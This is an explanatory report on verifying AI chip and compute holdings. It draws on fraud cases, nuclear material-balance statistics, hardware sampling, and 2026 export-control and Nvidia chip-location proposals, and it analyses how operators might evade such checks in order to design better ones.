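shortfall = bitcoins owed to customers − bitcoins the exchange controlled

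*The missing MtGox bitcoins* (Nilsson, 2015) makes a version of this comparison for the MtGox exchange, which collapsed in 2014. Nilsson, an independent investigator, added up the deposits and withdrawals in leaked company records to estimate what the exchange should have held. He then identified more than two million of its bitcoin addresses, which work rather like account numbers, and added up what they held at each date.

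A small shortfall in the exchange's bitcoins appeared in August 2011 and grew to several hundred thousand by the end of that year. By mid-2013 the exchange had almost no bitcoins left to spend. It should have held about 950,000 when it collapsed. It later found 200,000 in an old wallet, and up to 100,000 of the 950,000 may have been its own, which leaves roughly 650,000 missing.

Most of this gap probably came from theft. Nilsson matched most of the logged deposits to real transactions, which ruled out large-scale false deposits, and found bitcoins leaving without any withdrawal entry. This is consistent with the court's findings, because Karpelès edited balances directly and later deleted roughly as many bitcoins as he had invented. Comparing balances with holdings would have revealed a shortfall from either theft or invented balances, but not which one caused it. The comparison might have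 exposed the shortfall more than two years before the collapse.

After a hack in 2011, Karpelès had publicly moved 424,242 bitcoins in a single transaction to prove that the exchange had them. This was good evidence of what the exchange controlled that day, but it did not show how much the exchange owed. Some bitcoins had apparently gone missing even earlier. WizSec (2020), the group for which Nilsson investigated, cites emails in which Karpelès and Jed McCaleb, the previous owner, discussed how to recover from a loss of 80,000 bitcoins.

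The comparison was difficult because the exchange held both of the necessary lists. Its bankruptcy trustee refused to release the addresses, so Nilsson relied on leaks, insiders and patterns in the blockchain. A regulator could have demanded both lists, but a dishonest exchange might leave customers off one or borrow bitcoins to pad the other. Verifiers of AI chips face a further difficulty because no public ledger shows where each accelerator is.

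### What fraud investigators report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its certified members about fraud that people commit against the organisations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

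Perpetrators created false physical documents in 39 per cent of cases and altered genuine ones in 33 per cent. They created false electronic files in 28 per cent and altered existing ones in 28 per cent. These figures overlap because one case could involve several methods. Only 11 per cent of cases involved no attempt at concealment.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of these schemes, compared with 15 per cent for internal audit and 13 per cent for management review. No other method, including external audit, accounted for more than about 5 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied nearly a third. The first warnings came from a company officer in the McKesson case and apparently from customers in the nickel case. An AI developer that relies only on automatic comparisons of its databases would miss a major source of evidence. The section on divided custody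 discusses how to protect people who report fraud.

Losses were larger when people worked together:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

The ranges overlap considerably, so a small loss does not rule out collusion. The figures also do not prove that collusion caused the larger losses. ACFE suggests that groups can get round controls more easily, which is plausible, but a larger fraud may also need more people. Collusion occurred in 54 per cent of cases at technology companies and in more than half of thefts of goods and equipment across all industries.

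Owners and executives also caused larger losses than ordinary employees, with a median of $475,000 compared with $50,000. Their schemes lasted longer, with a median of 23 months compared with eight.

### How selection limits the evidence

Like the chip-smuggling cases, the frauds in this section are known only because the concealment eventually failed. Water in an oil tank may be easier to discover than a false disposal form, so published cases may overrepresent the first kind of fraud. Court records also miss some frauds that were discovered. In ACFE's survey, victims did not refer 46 per cent of cases to law enforcement, and 35 per cent of those victims gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI developer that depends on the trust of customers and governments might well share that fear.

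Surveys of investigators include some cases that never reach court, but they count only fraud that somebody found and investigated. ACFE also required that the investigation be complete and the culprit's identity reasonably certain. Because respondents chose their largest case, the typical loss is probably higher than in a random sample of investigations.

Unequal chances of detection can also distort comparisons within the survey:

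true ratio of group to solo frauds = observed ratio × (chance of finding a solo fraud ÷ chance of finding a group fraud)

The observed ratio of group to solo frauds is 49 to 51, or about 0.96. If investigators were twice as likely to find a solo fraud, the true ratio would be 1.92, and groups would commit about 66 per cent of all frauds. If they were twice as likely to find a group fraud, perhaps because more people could talk, the share would be about 32 per cent. The survey cannot show which is closer to the truth. Similarly, the 43 per cent figure for tips is the share of detected frauds found through tips, not the chance that somebody will report a given fraud.

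ACFE's survey cannot provide a base rate for AI companies, meaning the share that falsify their hardware or compute records in a given period. Calculating that share would require counting both honest and dishonest companies, and ACFE counts neither. Its estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud is its members' opinion, not a measurement. The survey also covers only fraud against employers, not employers' deception of regulators.

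Individual cases are more useful for judging a particular check. A single tank of water under a layer of oil shows that testing the surface is inadequate, even if such tanks are rare. A verifier can likewise reject an equally superficial test of accelerators without knowing how many operators would try to cheat it.

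## Material balances for chips and compute

Nuclear plants check their stock records with a material balance, which compares a physical count with what should be left after every recorded movement since the last one:

unaccounted-for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and removes 35 should have 105 left. If staff find only 103, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but they could also be stuck in a pipe, or a scale could be wrong. A negative result, meaning more material than the records allow for, also needs an explanation.

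*Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes two ideas that inspectors can use to decide how good a material account has to be. A significant quantity is the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Timely detection means noticing a loss soon enough, given how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. For AI compute, a verifier could treat the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the significant quantity. The deadline for detection would then depend on how quickly a hidden training run could reach that threshold.

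### Measurement error and the alarm threshold

Suppose the plant measures each of the four quantities with a standard deviation, a measure of typical error, of 0.5 kilograms. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1 kilogram

Even a plant that has diverted nothing will therefore rarely get a balance of exactly zero, so the verifier has to decide how large a loss should trigger an investigation. *SNIF* (2010), a proposal for finding hidden reactors by their neutrino emissions, sets its alarm threshold by choosing in advance how many false alarms to tolerate. In a material balance, a false alarm is a warning when nothing is missing. Failing to flag a real loss is called a missed alarm.

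The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, according to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021). *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) uses the same targets. Both studies concern reactor monitoring, but the same statistics apply to a material balance.

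If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations, or 1.64 kilograms at this plant. The missing 2 kilograms would trigger an alarm, while the 1.5 kilograms that Smirnov stole from Luch probably would not. A thief who took exactly 1.64 kilograms would have an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 90 per cent sure of an alarm, the loss has to be larger:

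(1.645 + 1.282) × 1 kilogram ≈ 2.93 kilograms

If the verifier wants only 1 per cent false alarms, the threshold rises to 2.33 kilograms and the smallest loss it can reliably detect rises to 3.61 kilograms. Moving the threshold can reduce either false alarms or missed losses, but it increases the other. To reduce both, the plant has to measure more accurately.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An honest operator with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. A verifier who responded to each alarm with an accusation would soon lose the operator's cooperation, so the first response should be a simple step, such as a second measurement.

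### Chips and the removals column

Counting chips eliminates most measurement error. An operator that starts the year with 100,000 accelerators, receives 5,000 and removes 450 should count 104,550. If the count is 104,530, 20 chips are missing, and the operator can identify them by serial number. Staff can misread a label or skip a rack, but they can correct these errors by checking again. The alarm threshold should therefore be zero, with any difference requiring an explanation.

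However, the total will still be correct if 20 recorded chips have been replaced with 20 unrecorded ones. The verifier can detect this by calculating a separate balance for each serial number, so that missing and unrecorded chips don't cancel out. A missing chip gives 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, and an unrecorded chip gives 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1.

Chips can be counted exactly, so a dishonest custodian has more to gain from falsely recording a chip as disposed of, which leaves the balance at zero. The verifier therefore has to judge whether the number of recorded removals is believable given how often chips fail.

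The best direct evidence on replacement rates comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which followed 448 Nvidia A100 accelerators for 895 days and 608 newer H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. Six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years give the annual rate of 0.45 per cent used in the first section.

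If chips fail independently, six replacements are consistent with a true rate of about 0.16 to 0.97 per cent, or 160 to 970 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. The H100s alone had a rate of 0.82 per cent, but this is based on only two replacements.

Faults are far more common than replacements. Cui and colleagues logged 16,642 critical errors on the same machines, or nearly 2,800 for every chip that staff replaced. Most critical errors require somebody to reset the chip or restart the machine, after which the chip can be used again. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have more than 1.2 million errors a year, so an operator who scrapped a chip after each one would run out within about a month.

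Erben and colleagues estimate one hardware failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which is also a fault rate. The next table shows how many removals a verifier would excuse if it accepted each rate as a replacement rate. The last column shows how long that many chips, running secretly at the H100's rate and 40 per cent utilization, would take to reach the EU threshold.

| Rate the verifier accepts | Chips excused per year in a fleet of 100,000 | Time for those chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
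|---|---|---|
| Replacements, all chips studied | 450 | 21 months |
| Replacements, H100s only | 820 | Just under 12 months |
| Hardware failures, one every 30 minutes | 17,520 | 17 days |

An operator that cites its fault rate to justify removals could therefore hide a large cluster. Even the correct replacement rate is better for deciding when to question removals than for approving them. After a year, a fleet of 100,000 would have had enough replacements to estimate the fleet's own rate to within about 10 per cent. But any false write-offs in that time would raise the estimate, as earlier thefts could at the Mayak plant.

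Requiring evidence for each removal is safer than allowing any unexplained removals. The auditor could ask for a chip's error history. The two H100s in the study would presumably have passed this check because they had memory faults before they were replaced. An A100 that suddenly stopped working might not pass, since many hardware errors on the A100s came without an earlier warning. The operator can also falsify the history, so a matching return record from the manufacturer is stronger evidence.

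### The compute balance

Nobody can store an accelerator-hour for later. A compute balance therefore has no opening or closing stock, only the work the chips did and the uses the operator declared:

unaccounted-for compute = compute performed − compute in declared uses

The fleet of 100,000 accelerators performs about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in a 30-day month at 40 per cent utilization. If the balance has an error of 5 per cent of that total, the error is about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the EU threshold. Over 12 such months, the result depends on whether the errors all go in the same direction:

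- constant bias: 12 × 5.2 × 10^24 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP
- independent monthly errors: √12 × 5.2 × 10^24 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A constant bias, such as one from a formula that always understates utilization, remains 5 per cent of the total however long the verifier waits. Independent errors partly cancel, so over a year they fall to about 1.4 per cent of the total, but by then the total is so large that even 1.4 per cent of it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

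At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold for one month would be about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If errors are independent, the verifier would have about a 61 per cent chance of detecting a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP completed within a single month. If the operator spreads the run over a year and the verifier tests the annual total, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. To reach the IAEA's 90 per cent detection probability for the year-long run, the verifier would need independent monthly errors below about 1 per cent, or a constant bias of no more than about 0.3 per cent. That would be very demanding, because training software and chip counters differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points in the Nvidia study described earlier.

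Even an ordinary rate of reported downtime could also hide a large amount of computation. The H100 machines that Cui and colleagues studied were available about 99.3 per cent of the time. If the operator of 100,000 chips reports the same 0.7 per cent downtime, that comes to 504,000 accelerator-hours a month. If the chips were actually working during those hours, they would perform about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is most of the compute for a training run at the EU threshold.

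Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chip will be imprecise, and consider them most suitable where a small fraction of undeclared compute would not be a major concern. They expect this condition to become harder to meet, because fleets are growing and developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability.

### Crediting declared work

Some earlier writers used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute one customer used. Baker and colleagues use it to mean comparing declared work with total work. They want the verifier to check the declared jobs separately, partly by re-running samples of them.

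The hard part is deciding how much chip time a declared job should have taken. Utilization can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One method is to assume that the operator ran the job efficiently:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilization, a job of 10^25 operations accounts for 6.9 million accelerator-hours. But if the operator actually reaches 50 per cent, the job takes only 5.6 million hours, and the operator can use the other 1.4 million for something else without creating a discrepancy in its accounts.

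The verifier should assume a high utilization, which protects against a very efficient cheat but penalises a less efficient honest operator. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and the operator achieves only 40, the operator will have 1.4 million hours that it cannot explain. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best rate that operators can achieve in practice, rather than a wild overestimate, and offering technical help to those who fall short, perhaps for a fee. Rivals might not welcome this, since it would mean sharing efficient software.

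A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips consume. The section on independent measurement covers the sensors, but there is also an accounting problem, because one reading can fit several kinds of work. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's fits either 200 units of A or 100 of B. An operator that did 200 units of each job could declare only 100 of each. The declaration would match both readings but omit half the work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only combinations close to the most efficient one that fits the readings.

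Another proposal is to compare the pattern of a chip's power use or data traffic over time with the pattern expected from a declared job. Each hour in which the patterns match counts as explained. An operator might be able to run a job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and nobody yet knows how difficult that would be.

### Repeated operations

Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so the chips perform more operations than the model's design requires. A developer that counts each distinct operation once, as is common, can honestly declare a total well below the number of operations the chips performed. In the example from the section on usage logs, a run declared at 10^25 FLOP had used 1.5 × 10^25.

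A verifier who measured the hardware would find 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for. The developer could truthfully explain that these were repeated operations. But a developer that had stored its intermediate results, and so repeated nothing, could give the same explanation after using the FLOP for a hidden job. Two such gaps could hide enough compute to train a model at the EU threshold.

Baker and colleagues would limit how many hardware operations a developer can claim for each operation the model requires. The strictest limit is a ratio of one, which allows no repetition. This limit would have little effect when a finished model is answering requests, because the ratio is normally one already, but it would make training substantially less efficient.

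A looser limit would allow for one full repeat of the forward pass, in which the model processes the text and makes its prediction. The usual rule counts six operations per parameter per token, two of them for the forward pass, so repeating it raises the total to eight, a ratio of about 1.33. Under that limit, the run in the example could account for 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to justify the remaining 0.17 × 10^25. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a developer that repeated nothing could still use 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP for other work without having to justify it.

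Developers could also exaggerate the number of whole jobs. Suppose a developer declares ten identical runs of 10^24 FLOP each but performs only one and copies the result. Re-running a sample would not expose this, because every declared result is correct, and the developer gains 9 × 10^24 FLOP of unexplained capacity. Baker and colleagues consider several versions of this trick:

- If the developer declares the same work many times, the verifier can search for near-duplicates and allow only a few, since a sensible company would save the first result and reuse it.
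- If the developer submits a program containing calculations that serve no purpose and that it never ran, the verifier can use software to look for them. It can also check whether the model performs as well as its declared compute would predict.
- If the developer can guess a model's answers more cheaply than by running it, the verifier can ask for the intermediate results as well as the answers.

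Some researchers think useless calculations would be the hardest to detect. That seems right, because real research code contains plenty of work that turns out to be pointless, and a verifier would have to distinguish failed ideas from padding. The link between compute and performance is also only approximate. These countermeasures respond to tricks that researchers have already thought of, and have not been proven to stop new ones.

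### If the books balance, was anything diverted?

Even if an operator's chip balance is exactly zero and its compute balance is within the expected error, several other things must be true before we can conclude that nothing was diverted.

The opening stock has to be complete, because a material balance cannot detect chips that were never recorded in it. An operator with a hidden building can therefore present a perfect balance every year. About 800 accelerators running at the H100's rate and 40 per cent utilization would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 months, and leaving them out of a fleet of 100,000 would omit less than 1 per cent of the hardware. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument, because better counting or measurement of the declared chips would not help.

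In the United States, the records needed for a complete opening stock often don't exist. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs. They suggest that BIS could extend the requirement that now applies to a special category of approved foreign data centres, which must keep such logs and report twice a year. The owner would still write the log. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier use the manufacturer's sales list and also follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips sold before such a scheme began would be harder to trace.

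More advanced hardware does not solve this either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that checks its work. The devices could then prove that nobody had used a particular set of them to train a model above a given limit, but the proof would not cover chips outside that set.

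The records of receipts and removals must also be accurate and complete. If a delivery goes straight to an undeclared site and nobody records it, neither the receipts nor the closing count will include it, though the seller's records could reveal the omission. Inspectors must also check that the chips in the closing count are real and working.

Even if all four terms are correct, the chip balance describes only the days when someone counted the chips. An operator could lend 9,650 accelerators to an undeclared site for 30 days, long enough to reach the EU threshold, and bring them back before the annual count, and the chip balance would still be zero. The declared cluster would be missing nearly 7 million accelerator-hours, so the compute balance might expose the loan if the operator could not pass those hours off as downtime or idle time. Counting chips more often would also help, but the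 intervals between counts would have to be shorter than a hidden run and too unpredictable for the operator to plan around.

For compute, the argument also requires that the declared uses are real and that the measurement error is too small to hide a prohibited run. An operator can also split a hidden run, doing half on undeclared chips and half within the measurement error of the declared ones. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. For the fleet of 100,000 chips, the compute balance would then have to detect 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which would require independent monthly errors of less than half a per cent.

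## Inspection and random sampling of hardware

A material balance is only as accurate as its closing count, and careful counting takes time. An inspector can read a label in seconds but might need an hour to open a server, switch it on and run a workload on it. At that rate, one inspector would need about six working years to test the 12,500 eight-chip servers in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. Testing a random sample is much quicker, and it has a known chance of finding fakes as long as the operator cannot influence which items the inspector tests.

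### How many items to test

A fake here means any item that is not what the register claims. It could be a replica, a dead chip listed as working or an old model with a new model's label. Suppose a share f of the stock is fake, and the inspector's test exposes a fake with probability t. The chance that one randomly chosen item is fake and fails the test is f × t, so the chance that it raises no alarm is 1 − f·t. For n independent choices, the chance that none raises an alarm is (1 − f·t)^n. Therefore:

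chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − f·t)^n

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f·t), rounded up

| Share of fakes (f) | Chance that the test exposes a fake (t) | Sample needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 59 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| Any | 0 | No sample is large enough |

When f·t is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ (f·t), so halving the quality of the test doubles the work.

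The formula is an approximation for large stocks. It treats each choice as independent, which is nearly true when the sample is a small part of the stock. The size of the stock then makes no difference, so 299 tests are enough for 100,000 chips or for a million. In a small stock, each genuine item that the inspector sets aside raises the share of fakes among the rest, so fewer tests are needed. If 5 of 100 servers are fake, testing 45 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whereas the formula would require 59 tests.

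Fleet size does matter when the verifier is looking for a fixed number of missing chips. If the 800 or so accelerators needed to reach the EU threshold in a year are missing from a registered fleet of 100,000, they make up 0.8 per cent of it, and the verifier needs to sample 373 chips. In a fleet of a million, they make up 0.08 per cent, and the sample rises to 3,744.

Fakes also tend to come in batches. If whole servers are fake, an inspector who opens eight randomly chosen servers and tests all 64 accelerators inside has made only eight independent choices. At f = 5 per cent, the chance of finding a fake is then 34 per cent, even though the inspector has run more than the 59 tests in the table.

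A similar problem arises when all the replicas have the same design, because a test will probably expose either all of them or none. Suppose there is an even chance that the design can pass the test. The chance of detection with 598 tests is then just under 50 per cent, not the 95 per cent that the formula gives for t = 0.5, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50 per cent. A second test of a different kind would help more.

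If t = 0, an inspector who examines every item will detect no fakes, even if all of them are fake. If the auditors in the Super Micro case only counted the alleged dummy servers and read their labels, a recount would have produced the same result.

### How an operator defeats a sample

An operator that chooses which items are tested can make sure they are all genuine, however many fakes it holds. It can do much the same if it learns the verifier's choice in advance. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are missing, and the verifier sends the operator a list of 299 serial numbers a week before the visit. On average, about three of the missing chips will be on the list. Finding three substitutes with convincing labels is far easier than finding 1,000.

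Operators may be able to defeat an inspection if they know its date in advance. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of verifying the location of exported AI chips, and one method it allows is "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits, so operators could move incriminating items before auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, since people allegedly relabelled the Super Micro dummies on the eve of an official visit.

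Operators can also hide missing accelerators by moving servers from one site to another between inspections. Suppose two sites are each registered as holding 10,000 accelerators, but the first is missing 400. The operator can bring in 50 eight-accelerator servers from the second site, pass the first inspection, and return them before the inspector reaches the second site, so that both sites appear complete.

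To prevent this, the verifier should get the operator's full list of serial numbers and locations before choosing which hardware to test. It should then choose at random as late as possible, preferably with inspectors already in the building, and start testing before anyone could bring in a substitute. If the operator can check afterwards that the draw was random, it would be harder for it to accuse the inspectors of picking particular racks to spy on it.

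When an operator has several sites, the verifier can send a team to each at the same time. If it lacks the staff, it can stop or record all movements between sites until the last count is finished. Inspectors can also put numbered seals on the racks and crates they have checked. An intact seal suggests that nobody has opened the rack or crate since the inspection, but it is not evidence that the contents were genuine when the inspector sealed it.

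Seals are better suited to a few days between counts than to months of storage, because researchers quickly defeated the ones in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite. Technicians also need to open servers for repairs, so if a data centre were permanently sealed, many seals would be broken for innocent reasons. Cameras can help make up for these limits. Avellar and Grunewald describe the laser curtain, a nuclear inspection system in which cameras and laser scanners monitor a virtual boundary around guarded items, so that a thief would have to defeat both kinds of sensor at once.

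A random sample can include only items on the list it is drawn from, so a verifier who samples the operator's own register may find that a listed chip is missing but will never select a chip that the operator left off. Shavit therefore proposes a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient training. Monitors would count the output of these plants, follow the chips to their first owners and record every later sale or loss. Inspectors would then test the directory by sampling from it.

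An inspector can also start from the building, choosing random positions and checking whether the chips there appear in the register. Neither method finds undeclared buildings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country.

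### Labels, power-on tests and attestation

The value of t depends on what the inspector does with each item.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | The expected number is on the item | Whether the number belongs there; whether the item works |
| Opening the server | The boards and chips look right | Whether they work; which individual chips they are |
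| Switching it on and running a job | The hardware works at about the stated speed | Which individual chips did the work |
| Attestation by the chip's own key | A genuine chip with the expected identity is switched on | Whether it is the chip in front of the inspector; what its owner uses it for |

Reading labels is the cheapest test and the easiest to defeat. Avellar and Grunewald recommend it for screening, with attestation to confirm the result. They also advise inspectors to look for signs of moved stickers, check that the equipment works, and check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance.

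Running a job would expose an empty case or a dead chip, and timing the job can expose an older model. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak rate takes ten minutes to complete a job of 2.4 × 10^17 operations. A chip with a third of the H100's peak rate would need half an hour at the same utilization. The inspector should bring the job and disconnect the server from outside networks before running it. Otherwise, a small computer inside a replica could pass the work to real accelerators elsewhere and return the right answers.

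The inspector needs attestation to identify a particular chip, because two working H100s run a job with the same results at about the same speed. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside. The inspector then checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier answer will not work.

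However, a server can forward the random number to a genuine chip in another country, and that chip will sign it correctly. Inspectors can prevent this during a visit by cutting the server's network connection. A remote check needs other evidence of where the answer came from, such as how long it took to arrive.

An attacker might also extract the key. Shavit writes that hardware-security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Physical inspection and attestation therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses. Attestation exposes a false label, and an inspector can look for the damage that faking an attestation would probably cause.

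### The 2026 proposals for checking exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald assess several checks that BIS, the US export-control agency, could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each check is to evade, based on their own judgement rather than tests. "High" means the check is difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a state, while "medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it.

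| Check | Effectiveness | Access needed | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, because of travel and staff time | Replicas and false labels |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Lower than a visit | Staged or synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit | Staged or synthetic video |
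| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Storage and trained staff at US diplomatic posts | Swapped serial numbers and replicas |
| Location from signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Network tricks; no coverage of chips that are switched off |

Before an on-site inspection, the company would submit its licence, inventory, rack map and delivery records. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample and take photographs marked with the time and place. The rating of "high" depends on inspectors testing the equipment properly, and would not apply if they only counted servers and read the labels. Because visits are expensive, Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has raised suspicion.

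Each fixed camera would hold its own cryptographic identity and be in view of at least one other camera, so that anyone who tampered with it would be filmed. In a walkthrough, an employee would carry the camera and follow the auditor's directions. The auditor could ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular server, which makes it harder to use a recording or AI-generated video. But this mostly shows that the video is live. The employee could still open a real server in the wrong building or show a dashboard that the company controls.

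The equipment also remains an unsolved problem. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald identified an off-the-shelf model with suitable identity features but could not confirm whether it records location and time in the video.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners, select serial numbers at random, and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Owners might have to use a large courier company, which would make it harder to send a chip from an unauthorised place. Staff would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

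This has a large advantage over a visit, since the tests take place in a building the operator does not control. But the deadline is only a rough test of location. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with good contacts might retrieve one chip in time. Retrieving many would be harder, and each would have to cross a border where customs officers might find it.

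Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace, but this depends heavily on the sample. A fleet of 100,000 chips needs about 450 replacements a year, so returning 299 chips would increase that number by two-thirds. An owner with 1,000 chips has four or five ordinary replacements a year, but would have to return about 260 chips to give a 95 per cent chance of finding a 1 per cent shortfall. Returns are more practical if BIS samples the whole exported stock or accepts a lower chance of detection for each small owner. The embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

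### Location from signal delay

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer from a chip shows that it must be nearby. In a delay-based check, a landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so if the answer returns in 5 milliseconds, the round trip puts the chip at most 500 kilometres away along the cable. It is probably closer, because the chip needs some time to sign and cables rarely run straight. A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

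A slow answer is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could send traffic by a longer route to obscure a chip's location. An operator could also use a private high-speed line to make a distant chip answer faster than the verifier expects. The verifier can guard against this by basing the formula on the speed of light in a vacuum instead of typical internet delays. The 5-millisecond answer would then allow a distance of up to 750 kilometres, a safer but less precise limit. Locations near a border would remain difficult to verify. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, for example, are too close together for small differences in delay to distinguish them reliably.

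An attacker who takes control of a landmark server can report false times, and someone who extracts a chip's key could have a nearby computer answer for the chip. To make evasion harder, Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a particular site and placing many landmarks near high-risk countries. Their rating of "high" still seems generous, because a state-linked group could probably lease a private line or attack a server, which sounds closer to their definition of "medium".

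The check also works only on chips that are installed, switched on and connected. It cannot detect diversion during shipping or distinguish a boxed spare from a smuggled chip whose new owner has blocked the connection. The verifier therefore needs a list of chips that have not responded, and should inspect a sample of them or ask for their return.

### Nvidia's location software

Researchers have built a basic version of delay-based location for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version, which estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The optional update was to be available first for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper.

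Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). In its technical introduction, Nvidia describes it as a free service for monitoring the health and inventory of data-centre chips. Customers install a program on their servers that collects readings and sends them to Nvidia. The program's source code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

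The service also checks each chip's identity and firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Once a day, or on request, the chip signs measurements of its own configuration. Nvidia compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on Hopper, so it does not cover the H100s used in the examples here.

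It is less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia says in its introduction that customers can view their chips grouped by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled them, but it does not mention measuring signal delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register, lists network delay among the signed readings that Nvidia receives. This evidence is second-hand, and a delay reading would check location only if Nvidia compared it with known landmarks. If the location is only what the customer entered at enrolment, the service provides strong evidence of a chip's identity but only weak evidence of where it is.

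Participation was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

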